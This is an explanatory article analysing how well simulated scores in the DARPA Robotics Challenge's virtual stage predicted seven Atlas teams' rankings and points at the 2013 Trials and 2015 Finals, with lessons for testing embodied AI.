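# Did simulated performance predict physical performance in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and what follows for testing embodied AI

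## The contest and its three stages

The DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) was a prize contest for disaster-response robots. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American military, ran it from 2012 to 2015. In the Virtual Robotics Challenge (VRC) in June 2013, teams guided a simulated humanoid through three tasks. Teams then used physical robots at the DRC Trials in Florida in December 2013 and the DRC Finals in California in June 2015. Seven teams can be followed through all three events with the same model of robot, a humanoid called Atlas made by Boston Dynamics. Their ranking in simulation can therefore be compared with their two later rankings on hardware.

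A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot's body, sensors and surroundings would behave, so that engineers can test control software without a physical robot. The VRC ran on Gazebo, an open-source simulator that the Open Source Robotics Foundation adapted for the contest.

### What DARPA wanted

DARPA created the challenge in response to the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. According to DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown* (2013), lethal radiation kept people from reaching a valve that could have vented hydrogen, and the hydrogen later exploded. Responders sent robots in to survey the damage, but Spenko, Buerger and Iagnemma (2018), the editors of *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, a volume of papers by the organisers and the teams, judge that effort largely ineffectual. In its founding announcement, DARPA (2012) therefore asked for ground robots,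 not necessarily human in form, that could do complex work in damaged places designed for people, using ordinary hand tools and vehicles.

DARPA's aim was supervised autonomy, in which a remote person makes the high-level decisions and the robot carries out the details. On the contest's website, DARPA gave the example of the command "Open the door". The robot should find the handle, apply the right force and steer its own limbs through the opening. In teleoperation, by contrast, the operator dictates each motion.

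DARPA deliberately degraded the communications link to push teams towards autonomy. An operator who steers a robot limb by limb needs a steady stream of images coming back and commands going out, so a slow link hinders that operator much more than it hinders one who sends a single command and waits.

Under the schedule announced in 2012, the program would start in October of that year, with a virtual event nine months in and physical events at months 15 and 27. The first two events took place on time, but the Finals slipped by half a year, from December 2014 to June 2015. Teams that won an Atlas in the simulator therefore had less than six months to get a real one working before the Trials (Boston Dynamics was not due to unveil the robot until July 2013). They then had another eighteen months before the Finals, a long time in which to change software, operators and working habits.

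### Four tracks, two of them through the simulator

Teams could enter by four routes. The table combines the structure DARPA announced with the numbers of teams and approximate funding that program manager Gill Pratt later gave in his slides *DARPA Robotics Challenge* (2014).

| Track | What the team developed | DARPA funding at the start | Simulated stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its own robot and the software | Seven teams, about $1.8 million each | Barred |
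| B | Software only | 11 teams, up to $375,000 each | Required |
| C | Software only | None (115 teams) | Required |
| D | Its own robot and the software | None | Not part of the route |

The virtual stage let people who could write control software compete without building or buying a humanoid robot. Cost and complexity would otherwise have excluded many of them, according to IEEE Spectrum's coverage when the results came out. Eleven Track B teams and 15 Track C teams took part, so most of the 115 unfunded groups never reached the competition.

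The Virtual Robotics Challenge also helped DARPA decide which teams should get the handful of Atlas robots it had to give away. Teams with their own robots had no use for an Atlas, and a score earned with a simulated Atlas would have revealed little about a robot with different legs, or with wheels. DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Rules* (2012), a draft from that November, expressly excludes teams with Track A funding. Those teams faced a design review instead, for which they had to show, among much else, a simulation of their own robot moving and handling objects, but nobody ranked them by that simulation.

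Six teams were meant to receive a robot, but seven went on with an Atlas. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which was already running a Track A project, also won a place in the simulator. It merged the two projects and gave up its Atlas, which went to a team from Lockheed Martin. Two other teams combined and used an Atlas supplied by Hong Kong University.

This arrangement makes the stages easier to compare. All seven teams used the same robot body in simulation and then in physical form, so differences in their scores come mainly from software, people, and the hands and other fittings each team chose. SCHAFT, the Japanese team that won the Trials, and KAIST, the South Korean team that won the Finals, brought their own robots and have no simulated scores, so their wins can't show whether simulation predicted physical performance.

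DARPA's 2012 specification for the Atlas robot called for a mass of about 150 kg, two legs with six powered joint movements each, two arms with seven each, hands with two or three fingers, and a head carrying stereo cameras and a laser scanner. DARPA required the simulator to accept the same commands as the physical robot and return similar sensor data, so that in principle a team could run the same program on both.

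### The Trials: eight separate tasks

Sixteen teams competed at a motor-racing track in Homestead, Florida, on 20 and 21 December 2013. DARPA set eight tasks:

- drive a utility vehicle and get out of it
- walk across rough terrain
- clear debris from a doorway
- open and pass through a series of doors
- climb an industrial ladder
- cut through a wall with a power tool
- carry a fire hose to a standpipe and connect it
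- find and close leaking valves

Driving, walking and the hose task had counterparts in the simulated stage. The other five tasks did not, because DARPA judged that simulating all eight, with several runs of each, would take too much time and effort.

Each task was self-contained, so failing at the ladder did not affect a team's score at the valves. A team had one attempt and 30 minutes per task, and could earn up to 4 points on each, with partial credit, for a maximum total of 32. The robots could use external power cords, wired communications, and lines to catch them if they fell.

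The link alternated between a good state, with 1 megabit per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, and a bad state, with 100 kilobits per second and a delay of 1,000 milliseconds. Pratt told Communications of the ACM that the delay in the bad state was 500 milliseconds, which is consistent if the larger figure is for the round trip. Even the good state offered little bandwidth for live video from several cameras.

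Pratt had said before the event that he would be thrilled if a single team reached half the available points. DARPA (2013) reported afterward that four teams did. SCHAFT scored highest, with 27 points, and three teams scored none. This spread is useful for testing whether simulation predicts physical performance, because there would be little to predict if every team had scored about the same.

### The Finals: one course, one hour

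The Finals took place at a fairground in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with 23 teams competing. DARPA combined the tasks into a single run, and the robots no longer had cords or safety lines. Each robot had 60 minutes to drive a vehicle down a lane partly blocked by barriers, get out, open a door and go through it, turn a valve through a full circle, cut a marked disc out of a sheet of drywall, perform a surprise task, cross a patch of rubble and climb four steps. The surprise task was to operate a large electrical switch on the first day and to move a plug between two sockets on the second.

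Each task was worth one point, with no partial credit, and style did not count. At least one robot fell out of its vehicle and still received full credit for getting out. Every team had two runs, one on each day, and DARPA counted the better one. DARPA broke ties by time, measured up to a team's last point, so a team lost nothing by trying for more. Three teams completed all eight tasks, so DARPA awarded them the $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 prizes by time, fastest first.

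Because the course was continuous, problems in early tasks affected later ones. A team could skip the vehicle and have its robot walk instead, forfeiting two points. If the robot fell or got stuck, the team could ask for a reset and set it upright by hand, but at least ten minutes had to pass before the run resumed. (A year earlier DARPA had announced that fallen robots would have to get up unaided, but only one managed to.) Two resets used up at least a third of the one-hour run. Two teams equally good at the valve task could therefore get different scores for it because one had fallen at the door.

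The communications rules differed from those of the Trials. For the vehicle, door and stairs tasks, which counted as "outdoors", operators had a fast link of around 300 megabits per second. The valve, wall, surprise and rubble tasks counted as "indoors", where the only permanent connection ran at 9,600 bits per second, a dial-up modem speed. The fast link opened indoors for one second at a time, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds in between. The blackouts grew shorter during the run and stopped after about 45 minutes. A robot that could do more by itself could keep working through the early blackouts, while a team that relied on teleoperation could wait and still score some points near the end.

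The organisers write in their chapter of the volume by Spenko and colleagues that "chance played a significant role" in the Finals ranking because each team had only two runs. They say ten or more runs would have been better but would have lengthened the event from two days to two weeks. The Trials had the same weakness, since teams attempted each task only once. Both physical rankings are therefore rough measurements, and even a perfect simulator could not have predicted the part that was due to luck.

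### Who was operating the robots

Despite the emphasis on autonomy, the robots relied heavily on human operators. Spenko and colleagues describe the level of autonomy at the Finals as modest, with generally only the simplest actions, such as reaching out to grasp a valve, done without an operator directly involved. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of the problem and partly to the rules, under which the blackouts were predictable, teams could use as many operators as they liked, and the tasks were few enough to rehearse. No team showed full autonomy. In *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018), from one of the Atlas teams, concluded that the most cost-effective way to improve the robots' performance was to reduce operator errors through training, practice and software that catches mistakes.

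A DRC score is therefore the score of a whole team, including its operators. In most present-day testing of embodied AI agents, meaning AI systems that perceive and act through a real or simulated body, a policy chooses the movements instead. A policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions, and a tester can run the identical policy many times in a simulator and on a physical robot. A DRC crew could see that the real Atlas was behaving oddly and change its approach on the spot, whereas a fixed policy can respond only in the ways it learned in training. The DRC is therefore only a partial analogue, and it probably makes simulation look more predictive than it would be for a fixed policy, because competent people can make up for much that a simulator gets wrong.

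### Three meanings of "predict"

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome that matters. An entrance exam has it if the scores forecast how students later do on the course. For a simulator, the term can mean three different claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

The simulated test may preserve the **order** of the entrants, so that those who do best in simulation also do best on hardware. DARPA needed only this in June 2013, because it had a few robots and many applicants. Any test that tended to rank the stronger teams highest was enough, even if it simulated falls and friction unrealistically.

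The test may predict the **level** of success to expect. In one invented example, three teams complete 90, 70 and 50 per cent of their tasks in simulation, and 40, 25 and 5 per cent with real robots. The simulation ranks the teams correctly, but its scores are far too high. In another, the simulated scores are 60, 50 and 40 per cent and the real ones are 40, 50 and 60, so the simulation gets the average exactly right but reverses the order. Level matters most to someone deciding whether to send a robot into a damaged reactor building, because knowing which of three robots is best is little help if all three will probably fail.

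**Transfer.** The test may show that a particular program will work on the robot. This claim is about a program, whereas the other two can be about a team. Checking it requires running the same program in simulation and on the robot. Any difference in performance is the sim-to-real gap, which can come from the physics, the sensors, the motors, or timing that is more forgiving in the simulator.

Teams could rank in the same order in simulation and on the physical robot even if none of their code transferred. A skilled team might win in simulation, discard its code when the robot arrives, write something better and win again. The simulation results would then be evidence of the team's engineering skill, but not of how well its original code would work on the robot.

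DARPA hoped the simulator would do much more than predict how teams would rank. Its 2012 announcement compares the planned simulator to SPICE, a program that electronics engineers use to simulate integrated circuits. SPICE had let them evaluate a chip design without first building it. DARPA wanted companies to be able to test new robot designs in the same way, cheaply and "with high confidence in the results", and it promised to validate the simulator's models rigorously on a physical test-bed. To meet these goals, the simulator would have to show how well a robot would perform, and its results would have to transfer to physical robots.

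The DRC's scores are most useful as evidence about order, since seven teams appear in all three rankings. They are much weaker evidence about level, because a points total from one event has no natural equivalent in another. The simulated stage had three tasks, and the Trials had eight with partial credit. The Finals also had eight, but with no partial credit, on a continuous course and without a safety line. Scores cannot settle transfer, which depends on which code the teams kept when their robots arrived.

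## How the simulated stage worked and what its score measured

Each team in the Virtual Robotics Challenge (VRC) attempted three tasks five times and could earn up to 4 points per attempt, so a perfect score was 60. Of the 26 teams that qualified, 22 scored points. Team IHMC, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, won with 52, and ViGIR, a US-German team, came sixth with 27. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), IHMC's final report to its funders, lists the team's score for every run. *Overview of Team ViGIR's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Kohlbrecher, Conner and colleagues, 2013) does the same for ViGIR.

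### The computers between operator and robot

Each run used two rented cloud machines and the team's own computers on its premises. DARPA's *Virtual Robotics Challenge Technical Guide* (2012), a draft from the same month as the draft rules, describes this setup. One cloud machine ran the simulator. The other ran the team's "onboard" code, the software for balance, perception and planning that would later run on a computer wired to the real robot. The operators reached that machine over a link that the organisers slowed and metered, and they could observe the simulated world only through what their own software sent them.

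Data between the two cloud machines moved fast and did not count against any limit. IHMC's onboard code received sensor readings 1,000 times a second and returned joint commands 200 times a second. The operator's link, by contrast, had a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds and a fixed data allowance for each run, ranging from 900 megabits down to 60, according to DARPA's announcement of the results, *Members of Top Nine Software Teams Move Forward* (2013). A run could last 30 minutes, so 60 megabits averages about 33 kilobits per second, far too little for ordinary video.

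Commands to the robot had a much tighter limit. IHMC gives the lowest rate as 64 bits, or eight characters of plain text, per second, which is 115 kilobits over half an hour. (*A DRC post mortem by Teams ViGIR and HECTOR* (Kohlbrecher, Romay and colleagues, 2016) gives 115 kilobytes for the worst fifth of the scenarios, probably an error in the unit.) At 64 bits per second, the addressing information that the internet adds to each message would have been almost a hundred times the size of the command itself. DARPA agreed to count only the content of each message toward the limit, and IHMC wrote DARPA an example program for doing so.

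IHMC kept within the data limits by reducing what it sent in both directions. When an operator chose a new position for a hand, the software expressed it relative to the robot's pelvis, at low resolution, in about 64 bits, so one such command could go out each second. In the other direction, sending a small camera image once a second took about 10 kilobits per second at the lowest quality. The computers at both ends kept a copy of the same three-dimensional map, and the onboard side sent only the laser scanner readings that changed it, which took another 10 to 20 kilobits per second. The image and map data together just fitted within the tightest limit. *A Summary of Team MIT's Approach to the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Tedrake, Fallon and colleagues, 2014) reports that MIT's team, which came third, compressed its movement plans by a factor of more than 30.

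The Open Source Robotics Foundation wrote a web application called CloudSim to start all these machines. It launched them in preset groups, or "constellations", as Boyer, Agüero and Gerkey describe in *CloudSim* (2013). The VRC's constellation included a router that measured the operator's traffic and interfered with it. A team booked a time slot, CloudSim set up the team's machines, and the system recorded the run and computed the score afterwards. Simulated cameras need a graphics processor, and a cloud machine with one cost $2.10 an hour and took up to 20 minutes to prepare.

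The foundation had planned to use Amazon's machines but switched to another company, SoftLayer, at the last minute. *Gazebo in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* (2016), a set of workshop slides about the simulator, explains that Amazon offered only virtual machines, with unpredictable response times. Delays mattered because a humanoid falls over if its controller reacts late. The foundation also modified the simulator so that it could pause for an adjustable time while it waited for a team's commands, whereas gravity keeps acting on a real robot during a delay. IHMC still missed some deadlines during the contest because its code was in Java, which occasionally halts a program to clear up memory. The team had to optimise its controller to prevent this.

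*Inside the Virtual Robotics Challenge* (Aguero, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) presents the whole framework as a way to run a real-time robot competition in the cloud. DARPA's Gill Pratt is a co-author.

### A simulation that had to keep up

The simulated Atlas had 53 degrees of freedom, meaning independent joint movements: 28 in the body, one for the spinning laser scanner in the head, and 24 in a pair of hands from Sandia National Laboratories. The utility vehicle had another ten.

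A physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates, in small time steps, how forces and collisions move each object. For the VRC, Gazebo used the Open Dynamics Engine, an open-source engine popular in robotics and games. Most of the computation goes into contact between objects. A walking Atlas touched the ground at about eight points, while a hand closing around an object made 20 to 40 contacts, with the force at each affecting the others.

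According to the workshop slides, the developers wanted a simulation that "just works". It had to stay stable in any posture, under any collision and whatever forces a team applied, because an unstable simulation can send a robot's parts flying off at absurd speeds. It also had to run at close to real time, since people were operating the robot. Greater accuracy would have made both requirements harder to meet, so the developers settled for "enough accuracy for task completion". Brian Gerkey, the foundation's chief executive, had described a more ambitious goal to reporters. He wanted successful teams to be able to run their software "virtually unchanged" on the physical robot, according to Robohub's *DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge a practical step forward on the long road* (2013).

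Even with these compromises, the simulation on the cloud machines ran at only about 0.75 of real time for walking and 0.65 for grasping, so ten seconds of robot motion took roughly 13 to 15 seconds to compute. This gave operators a third to a half more time to think than they would have had with a real robot moving at the same pace.

Some physical quantities also had to be less realistic. IHMC found early on that the model's joint damping, which resists movement, and the inertia of its smaller parts were extremely large. The foundation then adopted physically plausible inertias where it could and raised them where the simulation would otherwise become unstable. It let each team set its own damping.

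The developers wrote substitutes for things the engine could not simulate directly. In the mud pit, a plug-in applied viscous drag to anything moving through it. One mathematical constraint simulated the thread of a screw, and another served as a harness, holding the robot up while a team started its controller. The vehicle had a special seat meant to keep the robot steady once it sat down.

The simulated vehicle's seat caused trouble for several teams. ViGIR found it sticky, and its robot slipped unpredictably whenever it reached for the controls and lost its sitting posture in every run. IHMC avoided the problem by keeping its robot just above the seat, braced on its left hand and left foot, while it steered with its right hand and worked the pedals with its right foot. MIT's robot entered the vehicle with a scripted jump and landed in positions from which it could not drive. Kohlbrecher,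 Romay and colleagues concede in *Human-Robot Teaming for Rescue Missions* (2014) that ViGIR's way of getting into the car would not have worked on a real robot. Points for driving therefore depended partly on finding a trick that suited this simulated seat.

### Three tasks, five versions of each

In the driving task, the robot had to climb into a vehicle, drive along a road with obstacles, get out and walk over a finish line. In the walking task, it had to cross a mud pit, rolling hills and a field of debris. In the hose task, it had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The hose task was simpler in the draft rules, where the robot would have stood with everything in reach and only had to screw on the connector.

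All teams faced the same five configurations of each task. DARPA planned to move the obstacles, the tools and the robot's starting position between runs, and to vary the friction of surfaces, so that a team could not win by replaying one memorised sequence of movements. IHMC noted a spigot close to the table and an unusually stiff valve in its runs. Teams could practise in example worlds that DARPA provided, but they did not know the exact layouts. They completed the tasks in random order, and under the draft rules anyone who shared the settings before the results came out faced disqualification.

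The technical guide also allowed for blackouts of up to five seconds and for lost packets. ViGIR built its communications software to keep working through both. Kohlbrecher and colleagues recall that the connection turned out to be good, and that the teams mainly had to cope with the delay and the limits on data.

### From percentages to points

The scoring changed between the draft and the contest. In November 2012 DARPA planned to score each run by the percentage of the task completed, measured by the distance covered in the driving and walking tasks and by how far the robot rotated the connector in the hose task. Only the best four of the five runs would count. A robot would score zero for a run if the acceleration of its centre of mass passed a set threshold three times. DARPA intended this as a measure of damage, since a hard fall produces a sharp acceleration and could break a real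 robot or hurt someone nearby. Ties would go to the team that had sent less data, and then to the faster team.

By June 2013 a run earned between 0 and 4 points, depending on how much of the task the robot completed, and all five runs counted. One bad run now lowered a team's score, so consistency mattered more. The change probably had little effect on the leading scores. Applying the earlier best-four rule to the published points would give IHMC 44 out of 48, or 92 per cent, instead of 87 per cent, and ViGIR 24 out of 48, or 50 per cent, instead of 45 per cent.

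What became of the damage rule is less clear. DARPA's announcement of the results mentions task completion and effective control by the operators as criteria, but not acceleration. IHMC's robot fell in one of its walking runs and still earned all 4 points. The draft rule would also have allowed this, provided the robot did not exceed the threshold three times. Whether or not the rule was kept, a fall by itself lost a team only time, not points.

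No two of the top nine teams had the same total score, so the tie-breaks did not affect their ranking. These teams had to work within their data allowance but gained nothing by using less of it.

### IHMC's fifteen runs

The table gives the points of IHMC and ViGIR, with each task's five runs in the order in which the team performed them.

| Task | IHMC | IHMC total | ViGIR | ViGIR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
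| Driving | 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 13 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Walking | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 4, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 18 |
| Hose | 4, 4, 4, 3, 4 | 19 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 6 |
| All | | 52 | | 27 |

On IHMC's first driving run, the robot caught an arm in the back of the car. The operators freed it but ran out of time, and the run earned one point. The second run also earned one point. Most of the trouble came when the team switched from the software for climbing in to the software for driving, with the robot's grip on the wheel too loose, the car in reverse or the handbrake still on. The third run earned 3 points after a recovery the team described in its notes as "fantastic", and the last two earned 4. IHMC calls only the final run truly perfect, because the robot got out of the car without falling. This suggests that the robot got out less cleanly on the previous run and still received full marks.

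The walking runs all earned 4 points, including the one in which the robot fell on the hills for reasons the team could not explain. IHMC had prepared for falls with a small library of scripted movements for rolling over, crawling, scooting away from obstacles and standing up, and it used them to get the robot back on its feet and over the finish line.

In the hose task, the operators' interface crashed during one run and the hose came unscrewed from the spigot in another, yet both runs earned full marks. The only point lost was in a run where the robot fell and ended up under the table. IHMC reports in its table of results that the robot got up and finished, but in the accompanying text that it was stuck there until time ran out, which fits the missing point better.

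IHMC's driving score rose from 1 point to 4 within the few days of the contest. Teams could keep changing their software between runs, and IHMC saved working versions so that it could go back if a change broke something. Its five driving runs therefore did not all test the same system.

The team had put as much thought into its operators as into its code. It regarded the VRC as partly "a sporting event" and let any team member try out. To qualify, a candidate had to run a task many times and score 4 out of 4 with high probability, and had to requalify whenever the software changed. Each operator worked on only one task and had a co-pilot.

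They practised on courses harder than DARPA's examples. IHMC built a road where houses hid the obstacles, a narrow canyon strewn with cinder blocks, and a series of four mud pits, each thicker than the last. For the hose task it made the connector heavier, lowered the table and swapped the positions of the valve and the standpipe. (It also made a landscape in the shape of its principal investigator's face.)

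### What earned the points

A VRC score measured how well a team's control software, interface and operators worked together with very little data. Among the better teams, at least, it did not measure how well a robot walked. IHMC finished 25 points ahead of ViGIR, with 13 of those points coming from the hose task, 10 from driving and only 2 from walking. Kohlbrecher and colleagues report that the teams in third to eighth place had similar distributions of points across the tasks.

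ViGIR scored 18 out of 20 points for walking, although its robot did little walking. The optional walking controller that the organisers supplied could not get through the mud, and a bug in it, which appeared only during the contest, prevented the robot from walking again after a fall. ViGIR's operators sat the robot down at the first gate and had it crawl backwards over the rest of the course. MIT also finished the course in all five runs, partly by crawling. Crawling was a sensible tactic because the scoring rewarded progress along the course, so ViGIR's score is not evidence of good walking.

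Driving and the hose task demanded more of the interface. IHMC's operators could record a sequence of commands and replay it relative to an object such as the car or the spigot, so that it still worked when the object had moved. Each command appeared on the screen before the robot carried it out, and the operator could adjust it, skip it or go back a step. MIT's robot could pick up the hose and turn the valve fairly easily, but lining up the nozzle with the standpipe took many attempts, with small manual corrections at each step. ViGIR aligned the two in only one of its five runs.

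The score was a poor measure of autonomy, even though DARPA had restricted data partly to encourage it. In the walking task, IHMC's operators planned the route and could move individual footsteps, and the display coloured the risky ones. The robot controlled its own balance. The team had also written two programs for driving autonomously, but it ran short of time to integrate them and had trouble with oddities in the simulated physics, so in the contest a person drove the car with the arrow keys.

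Readiness for Gazebo also mattered. IHMC had its own simulator, but it assigned two people early on to make its code work in Gazebo and kept testing against the newest versions. When Gazebo crashed after about ten minutes of simulated time, the team gave its control software to Gazebo's developers so they could find the fault, which was a large memory leak.

The University of Washington's *Symbiotic Optimization of Behavior* (2015) reports a less favorable experience. The university's team used a second, faster simulator, MuJoCo, to try out many possible movements in advance and choose the best one, updating the plan about 30 times a second. Whatever worked in MuJoCo nearly always worked in Gazebo too. But the quick, forceful movements this method produced caused Gazebo to report large accelerations that had not occurred. The control software treated these as slips, and its attempts to correct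 them really did disturb the robot.

The team discovered the fault on the first day of the contest, too late to fix it, and did not advance. It had put off switching to Gazebo until the last minute, partly because its members were reluctant to leave MuJoCo and partly because the foundation was slow to settle on a final version. The University of Washington thought the problem was unlikely to arise with real sensors. If that is right, the team lost points because of a flaw in the test, although it would probably have found the flaw if it had switched earlier.

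No team lost a run to a broken robot. The simulated Atlas could fall off a hill or out of a car and stand up undamaged, without needing its joints recalibrated. Operators could practise a fall, or the manoeuvre that caused it, whenever they had a free computer. Software did fail, but the draft rules let teams restart a crashed program with the robot where it had stopped and the clock still running. The acceleration threshold was DARPA's one attempt to penalise rough handling, and it is hard to find a run in the published scores where a team incurred the penalty.

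## Did the simulated ranking hold on hardware?

The simulated ranking mostly held. The teams that scored highest with the simulated Atlas in June 2013 also tended to score highest with the real one, six months later at the Trials and two years later at the Finals. IHMC was the best of the seven Atlas teams all three times. HKU, the team using Hong Kong University's robot, was the worst of them at both physical events. With only seven teams, the true relationship could be much weaker than the one in the table.

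| Team | VRC points (of 60) | Trials points (of 32) | Finals points (of 8) | Finals place (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 20 | 8 | 2nd |
| WPI | 39 | 11 | 7 | 7th |
| MIT | 34 | 16 | 7 | 6th |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 11 | 5 | 9th |
| ViGIR | 27 | 8 | 3 | 16th |
| TROOPER | 24 | 9 | 2 | 18th |
| HKU | 25 and 23 (two teams, later merged) | 3 | 0 | joint last |

DARPA published the VRC points for the top nine teams and the standings of all 23 teams at the Finals. It announced only the eight highest scores from the Trials, and Live Science's *Japanese Humanoid Robot Dominates DARPA Challenge* gives the rest. WPI is Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, whose team was called WRECS until 2014 and WPI-CMU at the Finals. TRACLabs is a company in Texas, and TROOPER is the Lockheed Martin team.

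The teams' scores changed much more than their ranking did. WPI earned 65 per cent of the available points in simulation, 34 per cent at the Trials and 88 per cent at the Finals. TROOPER earned 40, 28 and 25 per cent. No single rate would convert both teams' simulated scores into their physical ones.

### How nine teams became seven

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) came fifth in simulation with 29 points, then gave up its Atlas in favour of its own robot, RoboSimian. DARPA passed the Atlas and some of JPL's funding to TROOPER, which had come eighth.

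The rest of the freed money went to HKU, a new team that combined Team K from Japan, seventh with 25 points, and Case Western University in Ohio, ninth with 23. HKU has no simulated score of its own, and TROOPER's 24 points fall between the scores of the two original teams. HKU therefore ranks sixth of the seven in simulation if given the higher score and seventh if given the lower. Neither choice is obviously right, since a merged team might inherit the better group's software or might spend its first months reconciling the two groups' software. The calculations below use both scores, and sometimes their average of 24.

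JPL is missing from the table because it never competed with a physical Atlas. Its later scores came from a four-limbed robot that the simulator did not model.

### Measuring the agreement

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two orderings of the same entrants agree. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Spearman's version, the most common, starts from the difference *d* between each team's two ranks. With *n* teams, the formula is:

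ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The formula squares the differences, so one team moving four places lowers the result much more than four teams moving one place each. Here is the calculation for the VRC and the Trials, with HKU at 23 points. WPI and TRACLabs tied at the Trials, so each gets the average of third and fourth place.

| Team | VRC rank | Trials rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
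| WPI | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| MIT | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TRACLabs | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ViGIR | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| TROOPER | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| HKU | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 5.5, so ρ = 1 − 33/336, or 0.90. This formula is exact only when there are no ties, but the version that allows for ties also gives 0.90, and the figures below use that version. With HKU at 25 points, TROOPER drops to seventh in simulation and the correlation falls to 0.83. These correlations are new calculations from the published scores, not figures from DARPA or the teams.

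The seven teams make 21 pairs. With HKU at 23 points, 18 pairs finished the Trials in the same order as in the VRC, one pair tied, and two reversed order. MIT overtook WPI, and TROOPER overtook ViGIR.

The VRC ranking matched the Finals even more closely. Using the official places, the correlation between the two is 0.96 with HKU at 23 points and 0.93 with HKU at 25. With HKU at 23, only MIT and WPI are out of order, though both earned seven points in the Finals. MIT placed higher because it reached that score five minutes and 41 seconds sooner.

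A correlation this high among seven teams would rarely arise by chance. Of the 5,040 ways to order seven teams, only 17 (about one in 300) agree with the VRC order as well as the Finals did, even with HKU coded the less favourable way.

The Trials are a useful comparison because they tested the same teams on physical robots and took place six months closer to the Finals. Their correlation with the Finals is 0.95. The simulated contest therefore predicted the order of teams in the Finals about as well as the Trials did, even though it was held earlier and used no hardware.

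The simulation and Trials rankings disagreed about a few pairs of teams, and neither was consistently better at predicting the Finals. TROOPER beat ViGIR by a point at the Trials, but ViGIR finished ahead at the Finals, as it had in simulation. MIT ranked below WPI in simulation but beat it at the Trials and, narrowly, at the Finals. WPI was well ahead of TRACLabs in simulation, tied with it at the Trials, and beat it by two points at the Finals. The difference between 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96 comes down to one or two such pairs, so it doesn't show that simulation was the better predictor.

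### How much can seven teams show?

It is reasonably safe to say that the simulated and physical results were related. How strongly they were related is much less certain.

Pearson's correlation (*r*) uses the points instead of the ranks, and measures how closely they fall along a straight line. With HKU at 24 points, *r* between the VRC and the Trials is 0.85. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.98. The VRC would be a poor guide to the Trials at the bottom of that range and a nearly perfect one at the top, and seven scores are too few to tell which is right.

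The result also depends a good deal on IHMC, which finished 13 points ahead of the next team in simulation and placed first in the Atlas group at both physical events. Without IHMC, the rank correlation between the VRC and the Trials drops to between 0.72 and 0.84. Pearson's *r* drops to 0.68, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.96, which includes zero. The correlation with the Finals holds up better, at 0.89 to 0.94. IHMC should stay in the analysis because identifying an exceptional team is one purpose of a selection test. But the evidence that the simulator could rank the other teams is thinner than the evidence that it identified the best one.

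A straight line fitted to the seven pairs of scores rises by about half a point at the Trials for each extra point in simulation. Its predictions are off by about three points on average, which is more than the gap between TRACLabs, TROOPER and ViGIR. It predicts 14 points for WPI, which scored 11, and 12 for MIT, which scored 16. For a hypothetical eighth Atlas team with 30 points in simulation, it predicts about 10 points at the Trials, but the 95 per cent range runs from roughly 1 to 18, about as wide as the seven real teams' range of 3 to 20. VRC scores could therefore help DARPA choose among a group of teams, but they gave very little indication of how many points any particular team would earn.

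The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) had a much better forecast of its own score. It built mock-ups of every Trials task except driving and practised on them with the real robot. In its final report, the team said it had expected full marks on the wall, door, valve and terrain tasks, two points for the hose and one for clearing debris. It had never attempted the ladder and was not confident of scoring there. These expectations add up to 19 points, and the team scored 20. IHMC reported the forecast after the event, so hindsight may have made it a little neater. The forecast also contained two errors that partly cancelled out: the robot fell during the valve task, and the hose task earned two points more than expected. Still, a few weeks of rehearsal on hardware gave the team information about its level that no simulated ranking could.

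Some of the disagreement between the rankings must be noise in the physical events. ViGIR's robot, for example, had been reliable in the laboratory but kept falling over in Florida before the Trials. Boston Dynamics traced the fault to a failing hip actuator, the device that moves the joint, and replaced it the night before the competition. According to *Team ViGIR* (2015), the final report by TORC Robotics, the firm that led the team, the robot took its first successful step on site one hour before its first event. Two more points would have put ViGIR ahead of TROOPER and raised the correlation with the VRC from 0.90 to 0.94. With a working hip, the robot could plausibly have scored those points, though nobody can know.

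Scores at the Finals also varied from one day to the next. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and finished with seven points, then completed all eight tasks on the second. ViGIR scored three points on the first day and ran out of time just short of a fourth. According to TORC Robotics, the team hoped for five or six on the second day, which would have equalled or beaten TRACLabs, but hardware failures held it to two. Atkeson, a member of the WPI-CMU team, recounts that its Atlas performed essentially the same way on both days, while CHIMP, a tracked robot that its builders expected to be the consistent one, fell and had two very different runs. One explanation he considers is that CHIMP's operators were trying to go as fast as possible, while WPI-CMU's were deliberately not rushing.

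Random error of this kind usually weakens the measured correlation. In a sample of seven, however, it can just as easily strengthen it, and the correlation might have been lower if the Pomona event had been held on two different days.

### The teams that never received a robot

The seven teams are also a selected group. By TORC Robotics' count, 126 teams entered the simulated track, and only seven went on with an Atlas robot. We don't know how the other 119 would have done with a real robot.

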